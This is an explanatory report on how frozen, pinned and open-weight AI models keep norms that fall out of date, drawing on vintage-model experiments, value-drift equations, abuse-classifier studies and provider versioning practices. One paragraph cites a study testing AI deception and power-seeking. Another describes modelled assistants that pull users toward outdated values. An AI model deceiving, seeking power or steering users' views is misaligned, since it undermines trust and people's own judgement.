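# Long-Lived AI Deployments and Never-Updated Open-Weight Models: How Their Norms Fall Out of Date

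## What does it mean for a deployed model's norms to be out of date?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in most current models) that the developer adjusts during training and then leaves unchanged. Someone who opens a three-year-old model today gets the same weights as its first users. Since then, society has changed, and so have some of its norms, the shared expectations about how people ought to behave, speak and treat one another. Normative staleness is the gap between the norms a system acts on and those now held by the people it serves.

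The gap matters most where a system stays in use for years. Companies build software on one version of a model and keep it. Regulators approve medical algorithms in a fixed form, manufacturers put models into phones and cars, and anyone can download certain models and run them indefinitely. There is fairly good documentation of how long such systems stay in use. There is much less evidence about their norms, and most of it comes from laboratory experiments and a few models that researchers deliberately trained on old text.

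### Train, freeze, evaluate, deploy

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the life of today's language models as four successive steps. The developer trains the model on a very large body of text and then refines its behaviour. It then freezes the model, saving a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and making no further adjustments to them. Testers examine that copy, for instance to see whether it refuses to help with malicious software. Finally, the developer deploys it, and the public starts using the same model that the testers examined.

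Conversations do not normally change the weights. When a user corrects a model, the correction becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next reply, and a new conversation begins without it. The Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that still makes the same mistake on a team's code after a hundred corrections. Features that seem to remember the user do not change the weights either. A chatbot that greets someone by name has retrieved the name from stored notes and added it to the text it is processing. Developers may also collect feedback and train a later version on it, but they freeze and test that version too.

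Continual learning means updating a model's weights while people use it. In January 2026 the Initiative judged that the most advanced models did not yet do this at scale. One obstacle is that neural networks tend to overwrite old abilities as they learn new ones, and a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else.

An advantage of freezing a model is that a test result continues to describe it until the next update. But the standard that the testers applied can still go out of date. Safety evaluations often include tests for hate speech, and the study *Hatevolution* (2025) presents evidence that fixed tests of this kind become unreliable as hateful language changes. A model can therefore keep passing a test that no longer matches the insults people use.

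### Where norms enter, and when

Norms reach a deployed system through three layers, and each layer has its own date.

The deepest source of a model's norms is pretraining, the long first stage in which the model practises prediction on web pages, books and other text. Developers influence the norms in this material only indirectly, by selecting, filtering or reweighting it, as *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) points out. The relevant date is the training cutoff, after which no text entered the main training data. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses a model's choice of verb tense to estimate which year it treats as the present. Across 13 models, the estimate missed the real cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. This finding concerns grammar, so it remains open whether moral attitudes can be dated as precisely.

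The most vivid evidence on moral attitudes comes from "vintage" models, which researchers train only on historical text. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes one that was built on pre-modern Chinese works and reproduces views on gender, ethnicity and hierarchy now considered offensive. The largest English example, talkie, was pretrained on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of text published before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) gave talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same twelve unfinished sentences on contested matters, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve. Talkie called marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful".

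The ten-out-of-twelve result overstates the contrast. The researchers were looking for contested questions, and they drew four of the twelve from a pool they had ranked by how far public opinion had moved. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so they made it choose between two poles. They also compared talkie with the oldest available opinion polls, which date from after its cutoff, and its verdict matched the majority on only five of the eight Gallup questions. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining text carries norms into a model, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be after three or ten years.

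Post-training is the later stage that shapes a model's manners, refusals and judgements. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate sample answers, then use preference optimisation, which trains it to favour answers that judges preferred. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed the stances of several models through both steps, using 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Fine-tuning largely set the stances, and did so early. When one small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, its probability of answering neutrally about immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first 9% of training steps. Preference optimisation on standard data then changed the stances little.

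WildChat also shows why the date of a model's post-training can be misleading. Its answers came from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and Bhatia and colleagues think that model's habit of giving neutral, refusal-like answers explains the result. A developer who fine-tunes a model on such a dataset today teaches it response habits from several years ago.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that post-training does not simply replace what pretraining leaves behind, at least on one subject. They trained models that differed only in what their pretraining text contained about AI systems, then gave them all identical post-training. A model whose pretraining text included about 1% of extra documents on well-behaved AI chose the harmful option in 9% of test scenarios, against 34% for a model with ordinary text. The tests concerned deception and power-seeking by AI,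 so the percentages don't measure how long old attitudes to, say, divorce would survive. They do make it risky to assume that recent post-training has updated everything a model learned in pretraining.

The outermost layer lies outside the weights. It consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation) and filters that block certain requests or answers. An operator can rewrite these in an afternoon, but how much that achieves depends on the weights. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a Llama model on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican majority opinions, then tried to overturn the resulting leanings. One intervention, applied during use without changing the weights, flipped answers at an average rate of 58% in versions that had been neutral throughout training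 and 2% in versions that had leaned Republican throughout.

Since the layers have separate dates, one system can have norms from several periods. Talkie, whose pretraining text stops at the end of 1930, is an extreme case. For fine-tuning, Levine and colleagues extracted questions and answers from old reference works, including an 1859 etiquette manual and a 1900 letter-writing guide. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 Anthropic model, to judge talkie's answers, and added synthetic conversations with another Claude model. They concede that this feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically", and an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after this process.

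Commercial models can have inconsistent cutoff dates too. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoffs that developers state with those that its own test detects. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic stated January 2025, the model's own answer was April 2024, and the test detected two boundaries, in February 2023 and December 2024.

### What staleness is not

Outdated facts are a better-known problem than outdated norms. A coding assistant whose training ended in January cannot have learned about a software library released in March. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of nineteenth-century Polish, summarises the main research on this problem, including a 2021 finding by Lazaridou and colleagues that models do worse on text from after their training period and that making them larger does not by itself fix this. An operator can supply missing facts through a search tool, but norms are harder to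 look up because they show in what a model recommends, treats as normal and warns against.

*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of remote work. Many employers once saw working from home as unprofessional, but it is now widely accepted, so a model trained mainly on text from before the COVID-19 pandemic could repeat the old assumption. Even if given current statistics on home working, the model might still advise a job applicant not to raise the subject. According to the paper, researchers have worked extensively on methods for updating a model's facts but have hardly explored the same methods for norms.

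Staleness is different from bias that was present at release. Liu and colleagues found that post-training exaggerated the imbalance of opinion in its material, at least when the models answered directly, without reasoning first. Such a model misrepresents people from the start. A norm is biased if it would not have suited the same population when the developer gathered the material, and stale if it would have suited them then but does not now. Many systems presumably have both faults, in which case a refresh (retraining on newer material, or replacement with a newer model) removes the staleness but may well reproduce the bias.

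Whether a norm is out of date also depends on whose views it is compared with. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) argue in *The Gold in Bias* that bias has meaning only relative to a chosen goal or reference, and the same is true here. If opinion on some question shifts in cities but not in the countryside, a frozen model becomes out of date for its urban users but not for its rural ones. Liu and colleagues found 200 survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States gave different answers, so a national average can fail to describe either group.

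A newer norm is not necessarily a better one. If a population turned against a minority, a model that kept to the earlier tolerance would be stale by definition, and many people would want it to stay that way. The public does not equate new with improved either. In Yakura and colleagues' experiment with 240 British and American participants, 61% of the group that used talkie judged beforehand that people today care less about being kind and honest than people did a century ago, and 41% did afterward. In the group that used GPT-5.5, the figure fell only from 54% to 50%. Staleness measures how far a model's norms are from current ones, and whether anyone should close that gap is a moral and political question. Partly for this reason, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review that began from 172 papers, defines alignment with human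 values as an ongoing process that has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups, so a frozen model can be aligned in that sense only as of a certain date.

### The age of a norm

A simple subtraction makes these dates comparable:

*age of a norm = today's date − date of the last training stage that shaped it*

A training stage's date is the date when its data ends. For pretraining this is the training cutoff, and for post-training it is the day the developer stopped collecting examples and preferences. Using the date training ran would give the wrong answer for talkie, which was trained recently on text that is mostly about a century old.

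A hypothetical bank runs an assistant whose pretraining text ends on 1 January 2022 and whose post-training material ends on 1 January 2023. The bank rewrote the system prompt on 1 January 2026, and today is 1 January 2027. The post-training examples covered how to address a customer whose gender is unknown, so that norm is four years old. They included nothing about fathers who ask for part-time hours, so any norm the assistant's answers imply on that subject comes from pretraining and is five years old. The instructions in the system prompt are one year old, but rewriting the prompt did not change the weights, so the norms in the weights keep their ages. If the bank then moved to a model with the same pretraining and new post-training material up to 1 January 2026, again with nothing about fathers, the norm on forms of address would be one year old and the norm on fathers asking for part-time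 hours would still be five years old.

The result is a minimum because a cutoff marks the newest text in a collection, most of which is older, and fine-tuning data may come from an older model, as WildChat does. Some developers publish no cutoff. *LLMLagBench* found none for Amazon's Nova models or DeepSeek-V3.

A model's age also doesn't measure the gap between its norms and current ones. Talkie and GPT-5.5 were on the same side of two of the twelve questions, even though their cutoffs are some nine decades apart. Whether the gap widens every year, and whether old models in wide use could hold old values in place (an idea known as value lock), are questions that need separate evidence.

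### Four kinds of long-lived system

An old norm is less of a problem when someone can replace it. Long-lived systems differ most in who can update them and who can stop their use.

| System | Who can refresh it | Who can stop its use |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned hosted model: the provider runs it, and a business has tied its software to one fixed version | The provider offers newer models; the business decides when to switch | The provider, for every customer; the business, for itself |
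| Locked regulated algorithm: it gives the same output for the same input until its maker changes it | The maker, often only with a regulator's approval | The maker or the regulator; a hospital or other user, for itself |
| On-device model: it runs inside a phone, car or appliance | The maker, for as long as it issues updates and the device can install them | The owner; the maker only where it can still reach the device |
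| Downloaded open-weight model: anyone can copy and run the weights | Whoever holds a copy, for that copy alone | Each holder, for their own copy; nobody, for all copies |

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a successor and recommend it, but cannot change the copies other people already have and often cannot know how many exist.

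## Does the gap grow every year, and has anyone measured it?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), published before ChatGPT's release, described the risk of "value-lock", in which technology that relies on a language model can keep older, less inclusive ways of understanding people in use after a social movement has changed them. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, for example, Wikipedia editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and promptly, and they also wrote and revised articles about earlier deaths. A model whose training text predates those revisions therefore keeps the old account even of events from long before its cutoff.

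Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up with changing norms. They thought fine-tuning might help, but only if someone chose the new material carefully and tested the result. They also warned that newer text may not reflect newer norms. News media tend to ignore peaceful protest and concentrate on violent events, so a movement can change what many people think and still get little or distorted coverage. These are good reasons to expect a gap, but they don't show how fast it grows.

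### A model of assistants that keep learning

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put the problem into equations. The three researchers, at Google DeepMind, imagine a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that keeps learning about its user. They represent a person's values as a point in a space with many axes, one for each value. *V(t)* is the user's position at step *t*, and *M(t)* is the assistant's picture of that position. At each step the assistant updates its picture:

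*M(t+1) = (1−λ) M(t) + λ V(t)*

Lambda (λ) is the assistant's learning rate. If λ is 0.1, the new picture is nine-tenths the old picture and one-tenth the user's present values.

The user's values change too. They fluctuate slightly at random, and three forces pull on them: the average values of the user's social contacts, the assistant's picture, and the environment. Tomašev and colleagues use "environment" to mean the set of values that would serve the person best under current social conditions. This set changes either gradually or in sudden large shocks. The paper calls the strength of the assistant's pull, α (alpha), "alignment strength", although it measures how much the assistant influences its user.

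For one user and one assistant, with the environment drifting at a constant speed *v*, the equations can be solved exactly. The distance between user and assistant settles at *v/λ* whatever the value of α, but a larger α makes both lag further behind the environment. At the paper's default settings, the user ends up 40*v* behind, compared with 20*v* for a person not influenced by an assistant. The assistant is 50*v* behind the environment but only 10*v* behind its user, so it looks nearly up to date to the user. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In their model, people judge an assistant by how well it agrees with them, so they keep relying on one that is about as outdated as they are.

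The researchers also simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants. In one experiment, they suddenly moved the environment by 0.8 in a space whose axes run from −1 to 1, then counted the steps until the population's average benefit returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer the more the assistants influenced their users (α), and it became much slower when α was above 0.25 and the assistants' learning rate (λ) was below 0.1. In a separate run with a shift of 1.5, a population with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with an α of 0.5 stayed far from the new environment and kept using the assistants heavily.

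These results come from assumptions, not data on real users. The model also defines benefit as closeness to the environment, so it counts every failure to keep up as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social change can be a moral necessity, but their equations don't account for this. The model is useful for working out which factors make a lag larger or smaller, but not for estimating the size of any real lag.

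### The limiting case: an assistant that never learns

A frozen model lies just outside the paper's subject, but it is easy to derive from the same equation. A model that nobody updates has a λ of 0, and the equation then reduces to *M(t+1) = M(t)*. The assistant's picture stays at *M(0)*, and the gap at any later time is the whole distance that people's values have moved since the freeze. How the gap grows therefore depends on how opinion moves:

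- If opinion drifts steadily in one direction at speed *v*, the gap after time *t* is *v·t*.
- If opinion takes independent steps of size *s* in random directions, many of the steps cancel out. The average squared distance from the start is *s²·t*, so the typical gap is *s·√t*, and it grows more and more slowly.
- If a shock moves opinion, the gap jumps by the size of the shock and stays there until something else changes.
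- If opinion swings back, the gap shrinks.

When opinion drifts steadily, an assistant with λ above 0 closes a fraction λ of the existing gap at each step, while the drift adds *v*. The gap stops changing when these two amounts are equal, at a lag of *v/λ*.

Suppose that half the customers of the hypothetical bank from the previous section approve of fathers working part-time on the day the assistant's weights are frozen, and that the assistant's answers match that split exactly. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, for several possible futures.

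| What happens to approval | After 1 year | After 4 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It rises 2 points every year | 2 | 8 | 18 |
| It moves 2 points every year, up or down at random (typical gap) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| It stays the same, then jumps 10 points in year five | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| It rises 2 points a year for five years, then falls 2 points a year | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| It rises 2 points every year, but the assistant keeps learning, with λ at 0.5 a year | 2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

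The gap does not have to grow every year. In the fourth row, it closes in year ten and then reopens in the opposite direction, and by year twelve the frozen assistant is 4 points more accepting than the customers. In the third row, the model has no gap at four years old and a 10-point gap a year later.

The table assumes that the assistant has no influence on its users. If it does, the equations of Tomašev and colleagues imply that users' values move at only a third of the environment's speed, given λ at 0, steady drift and the default settings for the other forces. The gap between users and the assistant then grows at a third of the environment's speed, and the gap between users and the environment grows at two-thirds of it. Comparing the assistant only with its users would therefore underestimate how far it had fallen behind the environment.

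In an extension of the model, the environment responds to people's average beliefs, as laws and institutions do. Tomašev and colleagues derive a speed of social change for this version that falls toward zero as λ does. This is the most extreme form of value lock, in which the gap stops growing because society has stopped changing. It would require everyone to use an assistant with frozen values, and the assistant's pull on its users would have to keep increasing the more it disagreed with them, as it does in the equations. Real people can presumably ignore, mock or replace an assistant whose views have become odd.

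### How fast does opinion move?

Survey evidence suggests that many norms change slowly. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research that models opinions mathematically, reports an analysis of the European Social Survey by Gestefeld and colleagues. The survey uses new representative samples from many countries at regular intervals. The distribution of answers was "remarkably stable" over time, and it varied less from year to year than between countries or topics.

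*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from 2021 in which an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3 summarised texts from several cultures. The model presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and it turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, into a message about immigration control. Australian and German readers would have found these summaries wrong on the day the model finished training. If that holds more widely, when a model a few years old fits its users poorly, the source of its training text may matter more than its age.

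Stability from one year to the next is only partly reassuring, however, because small changes in the same direction add up over a decade, and an average across all topics can hide the few on which opinion moves quickly. *Opinion dynamics* itself mentions one sustained trend in the United States and some other countries, growing hostility between supporters of rival parties, but adds that this trend is far from worldwide.

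### Change or noise

Measuring a slow drift requires separating it from the ordinary inconsistency of human judgement. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found a lot of this inconsistency. They asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, such as the number of child dependents, past violent crimes and years on the waiting list. Each session contained 60 choices, including six cases that appeared twice, in varying order so that participants would not simply remember their answers. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

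On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6–20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs between the patients. Keswani and colleagues also trained simple AI models to predict each person's choices. One type of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the participants with the least stable answers and reasoning than for the most stable group. For the least stable group, a model trained on one session also tended to be less accurate on later answers. This trend was clear for three of the four training sessions, and it was weaker for everyone else.

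Keswani and colleagues held their sessions over no more than about two weeks and say they measured change over days, so their study is poor evidence of norms shifting over years. It is useful mainly as a warning about measurement. As the sessions went on, some participants based their decisions on fewer features of the patients. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and the researchers could not tell which from the choices alone. An AI developer ought to update a model if people have worked out what matters to them, but not if they are just tired.

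Fast learning is less attractive than the formula *v/λ* suggests. A high λ keeps the lag short, but it also makes the assistant copy short-lived fluctuations, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that rapid adjustment could cause a system to oscillate. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client during a negotiation on a manager's orders. People often compromise for a while and then return to their values, so an assistant that updated on this one episode would misjudge the employee's values.

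Surveys of whole populations avoid part of the problem, because people who switch in opposite directions largely cancel one another out. But two surveys of 1,000 people each can still differ by about 4 points through sampling error alone. A norm that moves by 2 points a year would therefore take a little over two years to shift by more than that error, and one that moves by half a point a year would take almost nine.

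### Abuse detectors tested on later text

Most of the direct evidence on ageing comes from abusive-language classifiers, a simpler kind of system that learns to sort posts or comments into acceptable and unacceptable from examples that people labelled. Researchers can train a classifier on posts from an early period and test it on later ones. They usually report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of abusive posts the classifier catches with the share of flagged posts that are abusive.

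This work began before today's chatbots. Florio and colleagues (2020) trained two classifiers on Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on tweets from September 2018 to February 2019. Over those six months, the classifiers' scores fell by 0.227 and 0.284.

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, used more than 250,000 comments that staff at a large German newspaper had accepted or rejected. They trained a classifier on comments from the year before November 2019, and its F1 score fell from 0.655 in that month to 0.473 in June 2020. The score of a control classifier, trained on the same number of comments from the whole period, including the later months, also fell, from 0.693 to 0.572, so some of the decline must have had other causes, such as harder comments. The gap between the two scores grew from 0.038 to 0.099, and this increase is a safer estimate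 of the effect of out-of-date training. Even that may be too low, because two-thirds of the control's training comments came from before the test period.

Justen and colleagues distinguish two ways a classifier can become outdated. The people who set the standard may change their minds about what is abusive, for instance after a new law on hate speech, or the standard may stay the same while the comments change, with new insults and new targets. Only a changed standard is normative staleness. The researchers think changed comments are the more likely problem in comment moderation, and their data fit this view. The COVID-19 pandemic began during the test period, and the word "corona", absent from the earlier comments, appeared about 3,000 times in March and April 2020.

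The line between language and norms isn't always clear. In Britain the word "gammon" went from meaning ham to being a political insult, which is a change of vocabulary. When a group reclaims a slur once used against it, the word stays the same but people's view of who may use it changes.

A longer interval usually brings a bigger decline, but there are exceptions. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared splitting a dataset at random with splitting it by date, so that the classifier trains on older posts and is tested on newer ones. On English tweets spanning 33 months, splitting by date reduced one classifier's F1 score by 17 points out of 100. A general-purpose chatbot model that had not trained on the dataset scored 7 points higher on the later tweets, which suggests that they weren't simply harder. On Chinese posts spanning eight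 years, the drop was only 0.7 points. Jin and colleagues suggest that the Chinese dataset was less sensitive to time because it dealt only with sexism, or because of how it was collected. *HALTT* (2026), which covers a dictionary of hateful terms spanning more than a century, describes earlier studies as consistently finding sharp drops, but the Chinese result is a reason to doubt that summary.

*Hatevolution* extends this kind of test to language models by measuring how well 20 of them identify hateful Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. Most did worse on later posts. GPT-4o, the best overall, had an F1 score of 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022. But every model with a stated cutoff had training data that ran to 2021 or later, and GPT-4o's ran to October 2023, so most of the decline falls within the period the training text covered and can't be a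 result of ageing after the cutoff. The paper attributes the decline to models relying on older associations because the training data contain more evidence for them. If that is right, a model's norms may already be older than its cutoff at release, because the newest ways of speaking appear in the least text.

### The test that is missing

None of these studies measures how the norms of a language model in long use compare with those of its users over time. A direct test would ask one unchanged checkpoint the questions from a repeated opinion survey and compare its answers with each wave of responses. The gap at the first wave would measure bias at release, and any later growth would measure staleness. A brief search found no such test.

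Two studies come close to measuring whether the gap grows every year. Yakura and colleagues compared talkie with early Gallup polls, but on too few questions to reveal a trend. Johnson and colleagues used one wave of the World Values Survey to interpret GPT-3's output, but they were comparing cultures, and a single wave can't show change over time.

Hosted models are difficult to study this way because they can change and old versions can disappear. Between two rounds of testing in the summer of 2021, Johnson and colleagues noticed that GPT-3's answers had become markedly better, apparently because the model had changed. The version they tested no longer exists, so nobody can retest it. Open-weight models don't have this problem. A researcher could download a checkpoint from several years ago and compare it with every survey wave since then, although any fine-tuned descendants would need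 their own tests. Researchers would also have to find questions on which the model takes a side, since many chatbots avoid doing so, and check that its survey answers match the advice it gives in practice.

### Can a fixed set of values stay adequate?

Some critics object to fixed values on principle, regardless of what surveys would show. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed statement of human values can keep an increasingly capable AI system aligned with them. His argument combines three problems: facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose, values such as liberty and equality have no common scale for weighing them against each other, and AI systems create new situations that the original statement did not anticipate. A specification becomes a trap, he writes, when it "ceases to update from the process it governs".

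The third problem matters most for long-lived models, because it could make a norm stale even if public opinion didn't change. In Spizzirri's example, a developer trains an assistant to get the user's explicit approval before taking important actions. Later the assistant becomes part of people's daily lives, and they trust it enough to approve things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant still follows its rule, but the rule no longer protects what it was meant to protect. A survey asking whether people value consent would show no change.

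Spizzirri goes further and claims that retraining on new preferences would not help, since people express those preferences in the old vocabulary. This seems too strong, because people often invent words and distinctions for new situations, and later training data contain them. He also announces a companion paper with a proof that nobody can guarantee that a frozen system stays aligned if they monitor it only through an indirect measure. Even without that guarantee, a system could work well for years.

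His argument is also less damning for many long-lived systems than its title suggests. He expects the trouble to grow with a system's capability and autonomy, and a frozen checkpoint gains neither on its own, though its operator may connect it to new tools. He thinks a closed specification is often adequate for bounded tools that do one task under outside monitoring. The German newspaper's classifier was tightly bounded, but it still became noticeably worse within eight months. Justen and colleagues could measure the decline because moderators had judged every comment themselves. An operator who doesn't compare a system's output with current human judgement could miss the same decline.

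## Why do businesses keep using one fixed model version?

A business that uses a hosted model has to name the model in every request it sends to the provider. In a request to OpenAI, a developer could write either of these lines:

```
model="gpt-4o"
model="gpt-4o-2024-11-20"
```

The first name is an alias, which the provider can point to newer models. The second is a snapshot, a name for one fixed model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI released GPT-4o snapshots dated May, August and November 2024. A program that used the alias could have moved from one to the next without any change to its code. Using the snapshot name instead is called pinning the version.

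Developers can't always tell from a model's name whether it refers to a fixed version or is an alias. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that OpenAI's snapshot names include dates up to GPT-5.5, but that the GPT-5.6 models have code names instead. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used dateless names for fixed models since its Claude 4.6 generation, but the same paper elsewhere lists one of these names, claude-sonnet-4-6, as an alias.

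### What can change under one name

A provider can change what a system treats as acceptable without changing the model's weights. Besides the weights, Abraham and Bucknall list the provider's system prompt, its filters, the documents the system retrieves, the computing effort it spends on each answer, and routing, which means deciding which model handles a request. The same model can also behave differently from one host to another. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a content filter to GPT-5 models by default, and OpenAI's own service does not.

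An alias exposes a business to all of these changes. A snapshot should fix the weights, but the provider can still change the system around them. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, calls it version drift when a name still refers to the same model but the provider serves it differently, and product drift when the name comes to refer to another model or stops working.

Facchini asked models to act as venture investors and gave them identical business pitches from founders who differed only in name and university. Only one of the models he tested in September 2025 was still available under the same identifier a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but by only about four-fifths as much. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar change in a pinned model over seven weeks. One component of the model's bias in answering yes-or-no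 moral questions halved, while another stayed the same to three decimal places. The researchers found no notice from the provider and could not tell what had changed.

Pinned models often stay stable. In the same study, Claude models gave the same answers 97.5–98.8% of the time when the researchers repeated prompts two to four weeks later. Pinning therefore reduces unplanned change a good deal but doesn't guarantee that a model's answers will stay the same.

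### The case for pinning

Pinning a model version helps keep a business's test results valid. Michaelov and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had a March 2023 and a June 2023 version, and that scores on a test of identifying prime numbers differed by as much as 60% from one version to the next. A company that had tested its software in March and used an alias, a name that can switch to a newer version automatically, would have had to discover the change itself.

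Testing a replacement also takes work. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business systems, describes applications that put a question through a safety check, work out what the user wants, rewrite the question, write the answer and format it. A language model may perform each of these steps, and developers have to check them all again when the model changes. The guide recommends treating the switch as a new release of the whole product. A business that keeps its current version avoids this work, at least until the provider withdraws the model.

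Audits are another reason to keep a fixed version. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), a guide to using language models in industrial control, advises engineers to pin the model and record its name with every decision so that they can reproduce its behaviour. Bias audits also depend on the tool staying the same. New York City requires independent audits of AI hiring tools, and Facchini notes that an audit result can serve as evidence for up to a year, although the tool may change during that time.

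Software engineers also say that two programs have a contract when one relies on the other to return data in an agreed form. The control guide treats the format of a model's answers as such a contract because a new version is more likely to break the format than to reason worse. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found several such breaches across versions of Claude. One version wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and another wrapped its answers in extra data.

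### Many developers do not pin

Despite these advantages, open-source software often omits the version pin. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) classifies this omission as a code smell, a recurring coding practice that does not directly cause a failure but makes software less reliable or harder to maintain. The paper's detection tool parses each Python file without running it, finds the calls to language models and flags those that use an alias.

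The tool flagged 2,472 calls in 72 of 200 open-source projects, or 36%. The researchers checked 23 flags by hand and found one mistake, but did not estimate how many cases the tool had missed. A larger study by the same group, *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026), found missing pins in 381 of 692 projects, or 55%. On files labelled by people, about 87% of the tool's flags were correct, and it found about 86% of the real cases.

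The two percentages don't show that the practice became more common. The first study mostly used projects that had more than 20 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, or that came from an earlier collection. The second included projects with as few as three stars. The tool checks one file at a time, so it can miss a version name stored elsewhere, and it might misclassify a fixed name that has no date. Open-source projects include experiments and hobby programs, so neither percentage is an estimate for businesses.

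The studies recommend pinning every call to a specific model version and changing versions only through a deliberate, recorded decision. This is sensible advice for reliability and maintenance, which are the effects they consider. For norms, the important part is the decision about changing versions, because a developer who pins a version and never revisits that choice also fixes the model's manners and judgements.

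### Silent updates

Developers who want to keep using one model version depend on providers to offer fixed versions and explain what they are. Abraham and Bucknall examined how well nine providers do this. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects users' experience but is not matched by public disclosure. Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, retirement policies and whether outsiders can link a safety test to the model being sold.

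The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. All nine providers included versions or dates in their model names, but only five documented a snapshot that customers could pin, and only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. Eight kept a public change log, but only two used it to flag changes relevant to safety, such as what the model refuses. None tied its content policy to particular model versions, so the provider's rules can change even for a customer who has pinned the model.

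DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, provides the clearest example of a lasting model name. Its alias deepseek-chat has been available since May 2024, and the model behind it changed across ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek kept the name so that existing programs would keep working. It documented the releases publicly, but a customer who never read the release notes could have used several different models without knowing it.

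The scorecard measures what providers disclose, not how often their models change. One person scored all nine providers. A co-author checked the evidence behind the scores, but nobody scored the providers independently a second time. The evidence came from public documents and ordinary customer access, so a provider with careful internal records could still score badly. Meta's service was open only to some customers for part of the study, which made several of its answers hard to verify.

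Abraham and Bucknall propose that providers log changes to system prompts, filters and routing within a fixed period, and repeat their safety evaluations if refusals change significantly on a standard set of requests. This would give businesses notice of many changes in norms, but they could decline those changes only if the older version remained available.

### What each choice does to norms

Suppose two banks launch identical assistants on the same day, one pinned to a model snapshot and the other using an alias that currently points to that snapshot. At first, both assistants behave the same way. For example, both guess a title from the writer's first name when a letter gives no other clue to their gender.

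Six months later the provider releases a new snapshot, trained on more recent examples of good service, and points the alias to it. The second bank's assistant now asks customers how they would like to be addressed. Nobody at the bank decided this, and the staff may find out from a customer. The first bank's assistant keeps guessing, even if its customers have come to expect to be asked.

The second bank has probably agreed to such changes in general terms. According to the companies' documentation, Google's aliases always point to the latest stable model, and Anthropic's "update over time". But agreeing that a model may change doesn't mean approving a new rule about how to address customers. Customers have no say at either bank.

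The new norm may not suit every bank either. A provider trains one model for many countries and industries, so a change that closes the gap for one business may open one for another. A newer model may also keep an older model's faults. Facchini tested the successors of models that were no longer available and found the same bias in favour of elite universities, though its size and form had changed.

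The first bank could avoid both problems by pinning the model and regularly reviewing newer versions, including their norms, before it switches. But this works only if the review can distinguish an updated norm from a mistake, and the usual tests are badly suited to that.

### How regression tests can hold back a new norm

A regression test runs a saved set of cases through a new version of a system to find things that used to work and no longer do. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of cases and running it automatically whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change. Developers check the results against earlier ones for problems such as new factual errors, weaker refusals and worse bias scores, then accept the update or return to the old version.

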